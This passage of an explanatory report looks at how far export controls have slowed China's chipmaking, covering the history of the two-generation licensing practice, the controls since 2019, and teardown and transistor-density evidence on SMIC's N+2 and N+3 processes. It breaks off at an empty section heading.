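# Measuring how far export controls slow China's progress in semiconductor process nodes

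## Process nodes, generations and the controls on chipmaking

Since 2019, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan have restricted sales to China of the machines that make advanced computer chips. Governments and analysts judge these export controls partly by how far Chinese chipmakers trail the world's leading ones, measured in technology generations or years. The size of this gap depends on choices that people who quote it rarely explain, such as what counts as a generation and what event counts as reaching one. Even an accurate measurement of the gap doesn't show how much of it the controls caused.

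### Foundries, transistors and nodes

A chip is a piece of silicon that can carry many billions of tiny switches called transistors. In each transistor, a strip of conducting material called the gate turns the current on or off. Layers of metal wiring above the transistors connect them into circuits. Logic chips use these circuits to compute, and memory chips use them to store data. Chip factories, called fabs, build the structures on silicon discs called wafers, then cut the wafers into separate chips.

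A foundry is a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the largest foundry and the usual benchmark for the state of the art in logic chips. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), a Shanghai firm founded in 2000, is China's biggest chip manufacturer and makes AI processors for Huawei, the Chinese electronics company. Most statements about how far China trails in logic chips effectively compare SMIC with TSMC.

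A process node is a named manufacturing process, such as TSMC's N7, and a generation is one full step from a node to its successor. The step used to have a plain physical meaning. A footnote in GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the US executive branch for Congress, defines a generation as a cut of about 28% in the feature size of a chip. The nodes of the time fit that well: 0.35 micron (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre), then 0.25, 0.18 and 0.13. A component that shrinks by 28% in both directions keeps 0.72 × 0.72, or about 52%, of its old area, so each generation roughly doubles the number of transistors that fit on the same silicon. The definition also converts a gap in size into a gap in generations:

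generations behind = ln(follower's feature size ÷ leader's feature size) ÷ ln(1 ÷ 0.72)

For a fab at 0.25 micron and a leader at 0.13, this gives 0.654 ÷ 0.329, or 2.0.

The formula requires a real length, and node names no longer correspond to one. In older nodes, the number was at least loosely tied to either the length of the gate or half the spacing of the wires. Manufacturers then shrank different parts at different rates. Gates stopped getting much shorter, because very short ones leak current, so engineers increased density in other ways. They stood the transistor's channel up as a thin fin with the gate wrapped over it (a "non-planar" transistor, as opposed to the older flat, or "planar", kind), and they packed circuits into tighter layouts. Each new node name is still about 0.7 times the last, hence 14, 10, 7 and 5 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre), regardless of the actual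 dimensions. The dimensions that set the density of TSMC's N7 are all far larger than 7 nm. Its gates are more than 50 nm apart and its closest wires are about 40 nm apart.

A node name now indicates little more than a process's place in one manufacturer's sequence. SMIC calls its recent processes N+1 and N+2, names that include no figure in nanometres, and it is outsiders who judge them to be "7 nm class".

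Comparing two manufacturers requires measured lengths, of which three matter most. Contacted gate pitch, or gate pitch for short, is the distance from one transistor gate to the next. Cell height is the height of the standard rows in which designers lay out logic circuits. Metal pitch is the distance from one wire to the next in a given wiring layer. The width of a logic circuit is a multiple of the gate pitch and its height is the cell height, so gate pitch times cell height largely determines how much silicon it occupies. Metal pitch affects cell height because the cell has to be tall enough for the wires that cross it.

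The patterns a fab can print limit all of these. Lithography machines project the pattern of each layer onto the wafer with light, and a shorter wavelength prints finer detail. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines for advanced work use 193 nm light, and the best of them, immersion scanners, put water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes them. A fab without EUV can still form very fine layers by multi-patterning, which uses several processing steps to form a layer too fine for a single exposure. Each exposure must line up almost exactly with the last, so governments have used the alignment error, called overlay, as one of the specifications for deciding which DUV machines need a licence.

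### Two generations behind

US officials used chip generations as a standard for export licensing long before the present controls. In 2002, GAO reported that US practice aimed to keep China at least two generations, or about three to four years, behind the global state of the art in chip production. These figures imply a new generation every eighteen months to two years. The Commerce Department's under secretary for export administration and a director at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency described the practice to GAO in March 2001 and acknowledged that it was unwritten.

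The Export Administration Regulations, under which Commerce issues licences, contained no such target. Under them, officials were to approve exports to China in general but hold back items that would make a "direct and significant contribution" to specified military fields such as antisubmarine warfare. The control lists set a threshold of 0.50 micron for chipmaking equipment, but it was far out of date. The frontier was at 0.13 micron, so the two-generation limit applied in practice meant 0.25 micron, about two generations more advanced than the written threshold.

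The Departments of Commerce, Defense and State all denied that a two-generation policy existed. Commerce wrote that no policy-level official had told GAO of one. State called the idea a flawed premise and cited the export licences for Motorola's chip plant in Tianjin as a counter-example. GAO replied that an under secretary is a policy-level official, and that this one had confirmed his account in January 2002, after he left office. It also noted that Commerce, in its detailed comments, had conceded limiting "certain exports" of chipmaking equipment to two generations behind. The Motorola licences were consistent with that limit, since they covered equipment for 0.25 micron, two generations behind 0.13.

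GAO seems to have had the stronger argument, though it made a concession by revising its text to distinguish the policy in the regulations from actual practice, which the regulations did not set out. It also did not endorse the target. It wanted the agencies to do the analysis before choosing a criterion, and it complained that nobody had studied the foreign availability of these tools since 1987.

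A second disagreement, over whether the controls were working, bears more directly on measurement. The president of the Semiconductor Industry Association told the U.S.-China Commission in January 2002 that the objective of keeping China two generations behind "is not being met". GAO agreed, putting the best fabs in China one generation or less behind. The Defense Department disputed this, citing a SMIC press release and a RAND study. GAO replied that the RAND study used 1997 data, while its own data came from Chinese manufacturers in 2001. An expert at the Naval Research Laboratory also put the commercial state of the art in 2001 at 0.18 micron, while the industry put it at 0.13. That difference is one generation, half the lag the controls were meant to maintain.

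State objected on different grounds, arguing it was almost self-evident that China would have obtained better equipment sooner without the controls. GAO declined to speculate about that. The industry association and GAO were asking whether the gap met a target, while State was asking what the controls had added to the gap. Both positions can be right, because a policy may miss its target and still have slowed China down.

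US export controls may not have slowed China much, because Chinese firms could buy equipment from other countries. In 2001 SMIC ordered a machine for making photomasks (the master patterns that lithography projects) from ETEC, a Californian firm. The licence took too long, so SMIC cancelled the order and bought a machine from Micronic in Sweden. The Commerce Department later approved the sale of a more advanced ETEC model. Exporting countries coordinate such controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, and GAO found that the United States was the only one of its 33 members concerned about China's purchases of chipmaking equipment.

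### From a couple of generations to as large a lead as possible

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, dropped the target in a speech on 16 September 2022. According to the White House's published text, he described the earlier approach as a "sliding scale" under which the United States had to stay "only a couple of generations ahead". He now wanted to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. His description of the earlier approach is more consistent with GAO's account than with the agencies' denials, although he was speaking about competitors and key technologies in general and did not mention the old dispute.

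Under the first aim, the policy succeeds if the gap is at least two generations and fails otherwise, so anyone who can measure the gap can judge the policy. Licensing officers can also use this aim to decide which tools to approve. When the frontier advances by one node, they can allow China tools that are one node better.

The second aim sets no target number of generations. Success depends on how large a gap other acceptable policies could have produced, so a five-generation gap could be a failure and a one-generation gap a success. What counts as "possible" also depends on how much the United States will accept in lost sales and friction with allies, and Sullivan put no figure on either. To judge whether the controls work under this aim, an assessor needs both the size of the gap and a counterfactual estimate of where Chinese fabs would stand without the controls. GAO set aside the counterfactual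 question in 2002.

The speech mattered because the October 2022 rules followed it within weeks. Kevin Wolf called it "a transformational document" in a discussion of the rules with Jordan Schneider, *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf*. Wolf is a former official of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, and his law firm represents many of the companies affected. He said older controls tied each item to an identifiable weapon or military use. The new rules extend to the tools used to make the chips for advanced computing, on the theory that a modern military needs the tools, the chips and the computing. Wolf saw nothing in the rules to suggest that economic advantage was their motive.

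### The controls on tools since 2019

Some of these controls apply by node: a fab that makes chips more advanced than a set node needs a licence to buy American tools. Others apply by the specification of the machine. The difference matters when judging the controls by the gap, because a fab can make chips more advanced than the node threshold on machines that fall below the machine threshold. SMIC did this when it made 7 nm-class chips on DUV scanners. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) gives the fullest account of the American rules and their dates, though it seldom gives the technical thresholds.

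- 2019: Under heavy American pressure the Dutch government stopped ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute, as IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) recounts. Press reports at the time named SMIC as the buyer. The line here was EUV itself, whatever the model. According to amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter, the machine had too little American content for Washington to block it directly, and the Dutch let the export licence lapse.

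- December 2020: Commerce put SMIC on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. The entry set a presumption of denial for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below, EUV included, and left everything else to case-by-case review. The Congressional Research Service summarises it more loosely, as a restriction below 10 nm with no licence needed at 14 nm and above. A listing is not an embargo. BIS reportedly licensed more than $100 billion of exports to Huawei and SMIC between November 2020 and April 2021.

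- October 2022: BIS moved from named firms to the whole country. The new rules required licences for tools bound for any fab in China that made logic chips with non-planar transistors or at a node of 16/14 nm or below. They set separate lines for memory, at 18 nm half-pitch for DRAM (working memory) and 128 layers for NAND (storage). The reference to non-planar transistors is useful, since a manufacturer can rename a process but cannot hide its fins from a microscope.

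- July 2023: Japan began to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, with technical limits for each type and no single node line.

- September 2023: The Netherlands widened its restrictions from EUV to what Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* calls top-end DUV machines. In technical terms these were immersion scanners with an overlay of 1.5 nm or better, which meant ASML's NXT:2000i and its successors.

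- October 2023: BIS added more types of equipment and extended the licence requirement to 21 further countries under American arms embargoes, with effect from 17 November, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In lithography the American line now ran at an overlay of 2.4 nm for machines going to advanced fabs. That took in two older ASML scanners, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, which the Dutch rules had left free.

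- September 2024: The Dutch government updated its own rules and took over the licensing of those two scanners.

- December 2024: BIS extended its foreign direct product rule, which claims jurisdiction over foreign goods that depend on American technology, to chipmaking equipment, and exempted countries whose policies matched its own. It tightened restrictions on 16 Chinese entities and added 140 to the Entity List. The new controls covered DUV and multi-patterning techniques as well as "node-agnostic" tools, which serve old and advanced processes alike. The 16/14 nm line for logic stayed where it was.

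- September 2025: BIS removed the Chinese plants of Samsung and SK Hynix, two South Korean memory makers, from a programme that let them import tools without individual licences, with effect from the end of the year. It also listed 23 more Chinese entities, some of them on the charge that they had supplied SMIC with controlled equipment. These changes concerned who may buy, and set no new node threshold. The Trump administration wrote a broader rule that year to cover affiliates of listed companies, then agreed to suspend it for twelve months.

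- November 2026: A further BIS rule took effect on the 19th, but as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes it, the subject is AI chips, data centres and transfers by foundries. It leaves the limits on chipmaking tools alone.

The 16/14 nm threshold stays fixed as chipmaking advances. In October 2022 TSMC was already selling chips made on its 5 nm process, three full nodes beyond the threshold, and each new TSMC node since then has widened the gap between the frontier and what the rules allow. In that respect the controls follow Sullivan's second aim rather than the older practice.

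The dates in the list are also poor guides to when Chinese fabs faced a shortage. The Congressional Research Service points out that Chinese firms can stockpile while BIS writes a rule, and can continue after it takes effect if general licences still permit some sales. Chinese firms appear to have done so. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024, according to the Hindustan Times, and one estimate puts at least 340 DUV machines in Chinese fabs, more than double the number at the end of 2023. Any slowdown the controls cause in SMIC's progress should therefore appear later than late 2022 or late 2023, if it appears at all.

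The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress on 2 April 2026, targets this stock. It would press the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers to match American restrictions, and would let BIS extend its jurisdiction to their machines if they refused. According to amuse on X, which opposes the bill, the Senate text covers every DUV immersion system and sets a 150-day deadline, with one possible waiver of up to 90 days. The House text allows 240 days. Either version would replace a threshold based on overlay with a near-ban on the whole class of machine.

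The bill would also end the servicing of scanners that Chinese fabs already own, which IO+ says means no maintenance, software updates or spare parts. Critics reply that Chinese firms might then take the machines apart and copy them. How soon such a measure would affect the gap depends heavily on whether a scanner without its manufacturer's support fails in months or in years, and neither side has offered much evidence on that.

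In early December 2026, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval the bill needed to join the annual defence package, according to unnamed sources cited in Maggie Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed that package every year for half a century. At the time of her report, it had not yet voted on this one, and the 2024 limits on tools still applied.

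## Identifying Chinese nodes by taking chips apart

TSMC announces each new node and breaks down its revenue by node every quarter. SMIC publishes no such details about its most advanced processes, so outsiders learn about them mainly by buying products and cutting open the chips inside. In July 2022, according to the Taipei Times, SMIC's stated core capability was still 14 nm, although it had told investors in 2020 that it was working with clients on more advanced technology. American limits on tools for 10 nm and below gave it an obvious reason to say little. Huawei also named no node for the phone processor it launched in September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*.

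Most of the public evidence comes from two firms that sell chip analysis. TechInsights, whose laboratory is in Ottawa, had almost no serious competition for decades. In June 2026, SemiAnalysis, an American research company, published the first public report from its teardown laboratory in Oregon.

### How a laboratory identifies a process

The laboratory buys a phone, laptop or mining machine and takes out the processor. In Huawei's recent phones, it must then strip off a stack of memory chips that sits on top of the processor in the same package. It can then read the markings on the silicon. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow Analysis* gives the marking Hi36A0 GFCV120 for the Kirin 9000S, a processor from Huawei's chip-design arm, HiSilicon, used in a 2023 Huawei phone. Such markings identify the design but not the foundry that made the chip.

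TechInsights attributed the Kirin 9000S to SMIC because of "various identifying features on the die", which its public summary doesn't list. Comparing the stack of wiring layers above the transistors with one a laboratory has already recorded can also help identify a chip's manufacturer. TechInsights later used this method to trace a Huawei laptop chip to TSMC.

It may become harder to tell which foundry made a chip. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, the SemiAnalysis report from the Oregon laboratory, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) write that the government has directed SMIC to license N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong, another Chinese foundry group. If Hua Hong copies the process closely, a chip with SMIC's dimensions could come from either company.

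To identify the node, the laboratory cuts slices thin enough for a beam of electrons to pass through and images them in a transmission electron microscope. Ahmad and Wagner made cuts in two directions. A slice across the fins shows the fins, the cell height and every second wiring layer, starting with the lowest, M0. A slice at right angles to it shows the gates and the other wiring layers. The laboratory needs both slices to measure cell height and gate pitch. It can also use X-ray spectroscopy to map the chemical elements.

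The last step is to match the measurements to a known process. TechInsights first found that the Kirin 9000S was more advanced than SMIC's 14 nm process but had larger features than the 5 nm chips TechInsights had examined. It then used measurements of the gate pitch, the fin pitch and the lower wiring layers to place the chip at 7 nm.

This method depends on a library of earlier teardowns of other manufacturers' chips. Analysts have to decide whether a new set of dimensions differs enough from the last to count as a new process, because a microscope can't show a process name such as "N+2".

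### The N+1, N+2 and N+3 finds

The first find was a bitcoin-mining chip sold by MinerVa, a Chinese company. In July 2022, TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* reported that SMIC "appears to have used" 7 nm technology to make it. The caution was reasonable because a mining chip repeats one calculation and needs little memory, which makes it an easy product for an immature process. TechInsights wrote only that the technology might lead to a "true" 7 nm process, with scaled-down logic and memory cells.

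Tom's Hardware reported in *China's SMIC Shipping 7nm Chips, Reportedly Copied TSMC's Tech* that the early images suggested a close copy of TSMC's 7 nm process, and that TSMC had already sued SMIC twice for copying. TechInsights then compared the two processes directly, found many similarities, and identified SMIC's as N+1.

The title of that follow-up, TechInsights' *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment*, is too strong. A cross-section doesn't show who built the tools, and SMIC had plenty of Western ones. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) point out in an earlier SemiAnalysis report, *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, that Chinese fabs could still buy the ASML scanner that TSMC had used to bring its own 7 nm process to high volume. SMIC did lack EUV, and the text of the TechInsights page more accurately says that sanctions restricted SMIC's access to "the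 most advanced" equipment.

Clarke's *Misplaced outrage over near-7nm SMIC chip* responded to press coverage that treated the discovery as a shock. It said that people in the industry had fully expected it, because they had long known of tape-outs on the process, in which designers send finished designs to the fab. The MinerVa teardown showed that SMIC had delivered a chip, whereas a tape-out shows only that a customer has ordered one.

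N+2 was a bigger step. Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro in August 2023, and by 12 September Patel and colleagues were discussing cross-section images that TechInsights had published. The phone's Kirin 9000S chip measured 107 mm², against 105 mm² for the Kirin 9000, which TSMC had made for Huawei on its 5 nm process before the controls cut off supply. TechInsights described N+2 as SMIC's second-generation 7 nm process and the most advanced it had identified from a Chinese foundry without EUV that could support a full system-on-chip. Because such a chip combines processor cores, graphics, memory and other functions on one die, N+2 removed the main doubt about the mining chip. Yole Group's *Huawei Mate 60 Pro*, another commercial teardown, also identifies the process as N+2.

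The third find came two years later, in the Kirin 9030 inside Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max. On 11 December 2025, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) announced that the chip was made with N+3, a scaled version of SMIC's 7 nm-class technology. Observers had debated for months whether the process was 5 nm, 6 nm or an improved N+2. N+3 was denser than N+2 but "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes that TSMC and Samsung sell.

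One week later, TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) described N+3 performance as approaching 5 nm-class technology. Both statements can be true, because the first is about dimensions and the second is about performance. But a reader who saw only the second would probably think SMIC was further along than the measurements indicate.

Only subscribers can see TechInsights' measurements. *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro (SMIC N+3) Huawei Mate 80 Process Analysis* (2026), dated 13 March, covers the chip's structures and materials. A later report, *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, reconstructs the full set of lithography masks and how SMIC made each layer. The public summaries list what TechInsights measured but not the values, so an outsider can't check how far short of 5 nm the process falls.

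### The SemiAnalysis teardown of the Kirin 9030

Ahmad and Wagner published many of those values in June 2026. They compared the Kirin 9030 with the MediaTek Helio G99, a chip for cheap phones that TSMC makes on N6. The two processes are natural to compare because TSMC developed N6 from its 7 nm process, and SMIC developed N+3 from its own 7 nm-class process. The chips themselves are very different, with the Kirin covering about 140 mm² and the Helio about 29 mm². These differences matter little for transistors and the lowest wiring layers, because the process largely fixes their dimensions. They matter more for the upper wiring, which varies with the design even between chips made on the same process.

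The table gives the main dimensions in nanometres. Some of the N+2 and N6 figures are calculated from the percentage differences that Ahmad and Wagner report.

| Dimension | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 63 | 57 | 57 |
| Cell height | 252 | 228 | 240 |
| M0 pitch (lowest wiring layer) | 40 | 32.5 | 40 |
| M1 pitch | 42 | 38 | 57 |
| M2 pitch | 42 | 40 | 40 |
| M3 pitch | 44 | 44 | 40 |

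The first two columns support the view that N+3 is a new process, since SMIC cut both gate pitch and cell height by 9.5%. The last two columns show why Ahmad and Wagner place it beside N6. The two processes have the same gate pitch, and N+3 is slightly denser because its cells are 5% shorter.

A single wiring dimension can be misleading. SMIC's M0 pitch of 32.5 nm is tighter than the 36 nm in Intel's newest processors, which are made on the far more advanced 18A process. Ahmad and Wagner used this comparison in their title, then called it a cherry-picked metric. James (2026) also used it in a headline, *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A*, but added that N+3 trails 18A by 38% in density. Intel can use a looser M0 because it moved the power wiring to the back of the chip, which leaves more room on the front. A ranking based on M3 alone would instead put SMIC behind N6.

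Ahmad and Wagner warn that their fin measurements are approximate and come from "a handful of cuts". The images they used to measure cell height are 562.5 nm wide, about one part in 20,000 of the Kirin's width if the chip were square. X-ray spectroscopy later showed that one slice intended for the graphics processor had missed it and hit a block of memory alongside. TSMC offers both a dense and a faster type of standard cell on N6. The laboratory found only one type in the Kirin, in all three kinds of processor core, but it took too few samples to rule out a second type elsewhere on the chip.

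The Helio gives a rough idea of the measurement error, because TSMC's process was already well documented. The laboratory measured its fin pitch at 34 nm, while published figures for N7, whose pitches N6 kept, generally give 33 nm. It measured the M2 pitch at about 43 nm instead of roughly 40 nm, probably because the wiring in that area was sparse. Errors of 3% or 8% wouldn't make a 7 nm-class chip look like a 5 nm one, but they cast some doubt on the claim that N+3 is denser than N6, which depends on a 5% difference in cell height.

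Cross-sections also can't show which wavelength of light printed a layer. Ahmad and Wagner say they can distinguish double patterning from quadruple patterning, but they decline to assign any layer to EUV. The belief that SMIC makes N+3 without EUV therefore rests partly on the export ban, though the chip's heavy multi-patterning is what one would expect from a fab with only DUV scanners.

They are less careful when they present the two chips as a way to see "the effect of export controls". They reason that one process is heavily controlled while the other can use the best Western equipment, but TSMC and SMIC also differ in experience, customers and design software. And because N6 is several generations old, the comparison shows what SMIC has caught up with, but not where it would be without the controls.

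Still, the two firms agree on the main point, that N+3 falls short of commercial 5 nm processes, even though SemiAnalysis would have gained from proving its rival wrong. Its report criticises TechInsights, which was up for sale at the time, for underinvesting in equipment. SemiAnalysis also uses the report to sell its own services, repeatedly inviting readers to commission a custom teardown and keeping its reconstruction of SMIC's process flow behind a paywall. But it published enough dimensions for another laboratory to check, which makes its report the more useful source for measuring the gap.

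### The Kirin 9050 Pro

Huawei's newest processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro, appeared on 7 September 2026 in the Mate XT 2, a folding phone, and then in the top models of the Mate 90 range. Independent groups had opened it within a month. Kurnal Insights, which photographs bare dies, published its pictures on 30 September. According to IT之家's Chinese news report *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟 9050 Pro 裸片显微照首曝*, they show two dies, each 11.13 by 10.84 mm, stacked one on the other.

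Geekerwan, a Chinese review channel, had a laboratory slice Huawei's Kirin 9050 Pro chip. Bùi reports in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* that SMIC made the upper die, which does most of the computing, on N+3 and the lower die, which holds cache memory and connections to other components, on N+2. If so, Huawei's flagship of autumn 2026 uses no new node. Huawei claims that transistor density rose by more than 50% over the previous chip, but it gets that figure by counting two layers of transistors over the same area.

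This identification is weaker than the earlier ones. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed it, and IT之家 attributes the same conclusion to a social-media analyst who worked from Kurnal's photographs. A photograph from above shows the area of each block of circuitry, which an analyst can compare with the same block on an older chip, but designers can also shrink a block by rearranging it. Ahmad and Wagner found that one type of processor core shrank by 22% between N+2 and N+3. They attributed most of the change to the process and the rest, probably, to layout. Tom's Hardware wrote on 7 October that fully understanding the chip would require an independent die analysis, perhaps from TechInsights or SemiAnalysis.

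The sources also disagree about what SMIC's nodes are equivalent to. Bùi puts N+2 roughly level with TSMC's N6, and N+3 slightly ahead of other foundries' 6 nm-class processes. On the SemiAnalysis dimensions, it is N+3 that matches N6. Gate pitch times cell height is 16% larger on N+2 than on N6, so Bùi's comparison overstates SMIC's progress. A reader who relied on it could conclude that SMIC matched N6 in 2023, two years earlier than the SemiAnalysis figures suggest.

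### Chips credited to the wrong process

The clearest error concerned the Kirin 9006C, the 5 nm processor in Huawei's Qingyun L540 laptop. It appeared soon after the Mate 60 Pro had surprised people with its 7 nm chip, so many wondered whether SMIC had advanced another generation. TechInsights took the laptop apart for Bloomberg News and found that TSMC had made the processor in 2020, about when American sanctions cut Huawei off, according to the South China Morning Post's *Huawei teardown shows 5-nm laptop chip made in Taiwan, not China*. Huawei had evidently built the laptop with old stock.

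TechInsights' *Huawei Qingyun L540 Laptop* names TSMC as the chip's maker mainly because the wiring stack and process node were the same as in the TSMC-made Kirin 9000, and because the package, which resembled the Kirin 9000's, dated from week 35 of 2020.

The second reason, the packaging date, may be weaker than it looks. Manufacturers commonly print this date as two digits for the year and two for the week, so week 35 of 2020 would read "2035". The Kirin 9050 Pro that Huawei exhibited in October 2026 has the same number printed on it, according to *Первый чип Huawei с технологией LogicFolding* (2026), a Russian news report, and Huawei can't have packaged that chip in 2020. If TechInsights took its date from a printed "2035", the date is weak evidence. The match in the wiring and the process would still point to TSMC.

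Huawei's Kirin X90, a laptop processor from 2025, prompted a similar mistake. Early reports put it on a 5 nm process, but a teardown that June identified it as N+2. Where the dies were made is also an issue for Huawei's Ascend AI processors, some of which contain dies made by TSMC.

Forecasters added to the confusion by naming a process before anyone had seen it. In September 2023, Patel and colleagues used "N+3" for a 5 nm process they thought SMIC could develop, and they expected a "true 5nm" chip from Huawei in 2025 or 2026. An N+3 chip did appear in that period, but it wasn't a 5 nm chip. Anyone who still took N+3 to mean 5 nm would have wrongly concluded from the December 2025 news that SMIC had reached 5 nm.

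### What a teardown can't measure

Production of a chip starts before a teardown identifies its process node. MinerVa said on its website that mass production of its 7 nm chip began in July 2021, a year before TechInsights reported it, although the site didn't identify the manufacturer. The estimated date of SMIC's arrival at N+1 therefore differs by a year depending on whether it is based on the start of production or the teardown report.

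For phones the delay is shorter, since laboratories buy them as soon as they go on sale. But Huawei must build up stock before a launch, and the chips inside rarely show when SMIC made them. Ahmad and Wagner found a memory package in one Mate 80 phone dated week 45 of 2025, in early November. From that date they can estimate when Huawei could have assembled the phone, but not when SMIC started making the processor.

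This delay makes SMIC look further behind than it is if an analyst compares the dates its nodes were discovered with TSMC's own announcements of volume production. Teardowns can also make SMIC look less far behind than it is, because a single mining chip proves only that SMIC could make some working chips, which is a much lower standard than volume production for customers such as Apple. The Taipei Times report made this point in 2022, noting that Intel had stalled on one process for five years because too few of its chips worked.

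A teardown can't measure yield, because the processors sold in shops have already passed the manufacturer's tests and the failures are never sampled. Patel and colleagues nevertheless tried to infer the yield of N+2 from the images. They argued that the fins, contacts and lower wiring looked clean and uniform, and that a process with low yield probably wouldn't look that way. They also cited Chinese sources who said yield was good, and forum posts suggesting that performance varied little between phones. They admitted that none of this was conclusive.

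The argument from the images is the weakest of the three, because a neat structure in a working chip is little evidence about the rest of the wafer. Untidy structures are also hard to interpret. In the Kirin 9030, Ahmad and Wagner found that the trenches for the M0 wires taper more towards the bottom than the trenches in the layers above. They interpreted this partly as a sign that such a tight pitch was difficult to make, but a slight taper is also deliberate, because it helps copper fill the trench without gaps.

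Product line-ups offer another indirect clue about yield. The analyst cited by IT之家 suggested that the yield of the finished two-die Kirin 9050 Pro package might still be low, because Huawei uses the chip only in its most expensive Mate 90 models. But Huawei may also just be reserving its best chip for its best phones. Estimating how many chips SMIC can make, and at what cost, requires evidence from outside the chip, such as the number of scanners in SMIC's fabs and the number of phones Huawei sells.

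## Comparing nodes by transistor density

Gate pitch and cell height can shrink by different amounts from one process to the next, so analysts combine them into a single figure, the number of logic transistors that fit into a square millimetre. Mark Bohr, who directed process architecture at Intel, proposed the usual formula in 2017. In *Let's clear up the node naming mess*, he complained that some companies kept advancing their node names with little or no gain in density, and he wanted every chipmaker to publish a density calculated the same way. Intel had an interest in this, because by his formula its 10 nm process was about 11% denser than TSMC's N7.

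### The Bohr formula

Bohr considered three simpler measures and found fault with each. Gate pitch times metal pitch doesn't account for the design of the logic cells, which affects how many transistors fit. Gate pitch times cell height is better, but it leaves out some design rules and can only be used to rank one process against another. Dividing a chip's transistor count by its area gives a result that depends too much on how much cache memory the designers include and how fast they want the chip to run.

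His formula instead averages the transistor densities of two circuits from a chipmaker's cell library, the set of ready-made logic cells that designers arrange in rows. The two-input NAND gate, or NAND2, is a very simple cell with four transistors. The scan flip-flop, which stores one bit and has extra circuitry for testing, is much larger but also very common.

density = 0.6 × (NAND2 transistors ÷ NAND2 area) + 0.4 × (flip-flop transistors ÷ flip-flop area)

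The weights reflect the mix of very small and very large cells in typical designs.

To apply the formula to a teardown, an analyst needs to know how many gate pitches wide each cell is. Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* puts a NAND2 at 3 gate pitches and a scan flip-flop, with 32 transistors, at 19. The formula then reduces to:

density = (0.6 × 4/3 + 0.4 × 32/19) ÷ (gate pitch × cell height) = 1.474 ÷ (gate pitch × cell height)

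N+3 has a gate pitch of 57 nm and a cell height of 228 nm, which multiply to 12,996 nm². Dividing 1.474 by that area and converting to square millimetres gives 113.4 million transistors per mm². The same calculation for TSMC's N6, at 57 by 240 nm, gives 107.7 million. Ahmad and Wagner published the same two densities, so they presumably used the same cell counts.

That match alone is only indirect evidence for the counts of 32 transistors and 19 pitches, because other pairs of counts could give nearly the same constant, 1.474. Angstronomics provides some independent support. It took the 19 pitches from an Intel presentation but assumed the 32 transistors. Its version of the formula gives 100.3 million transistors per square millimetre for Intel's 10 nm process, close to the 100.8 million that Intel lists.

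| Process | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Bohr density (million per mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+2 | 63 | 252 | 92.8 |
| TSMC N6 | 57 | 240 | 107.7 |
| SMIC N+3 | 57 | 228 | 113.4 |
| TSMC N5 | 51 | 210 | 137.6 |

Angstronomics measured the N5 dimensions on microscope images of Apple's A15 processor.

SMIC gained about 22% in density between N+2 and N+3, far less than the doubling that a new generation once brought. TSMC's steps no longer double density either, but Angstronomics puts N5 at 1.52 times the density of N7, a much bigger step than SMIC's.

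The 22% depends on an assumption about the gaps between neighbouring cells. Older processes separate cells with two dummy gates, which switch nothing, while newer ones use only one. The older arrangement, called a double diffusion break, makes every cell one gate pitch wider and lowers the constant from 1.474 to 1.24. This is why N7 is less dense than N6, at 90.6 million, although the two have the same gate pitch and cell height. SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry site, reported that Intel attributed a gain of about 20% on its 10 nm process to switching from two dummy gates to one.

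The sizes of Huawei's processor cores suggest that N+2 no longer used double diffusion breaks. If it did, its density would be about 78 million and N+3 would be 45% denser. Between the two processes, the change in pitches alone should shrink a circuit by 18%, and a change of diffusion break as well would make that 31%. The Kirin 9030's middle core, whose design had barely changed, shrank by 22%, and the largest core, excluding its private cache, shrank by 21%. Both figures are much closer to 18% than to 31%.

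N+3's 5% lead over N6 is less certain. Angstronomics warns that the width of large cells can vary between processes with the same pitches, depending on how tightly the wiring fits. If N+3's flip-flop were 20 gate pitches wide instead of 19, the node's density would be 2.3% lower, which is nearly half the lead. The errors in measuring cell height could account for the rest.

SMIC reached this density with finer patterns and three layout techniques. It gives each transistor two fins, where the first fin-based processes used three or four. It also places the gate's contact directly above the working part of the transistor, which N6 doesn't do. Both techniques reduce the cell height. The third, the single diffusion break, makes the cells narrower.

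### Foundry claims, cell libraries and memory

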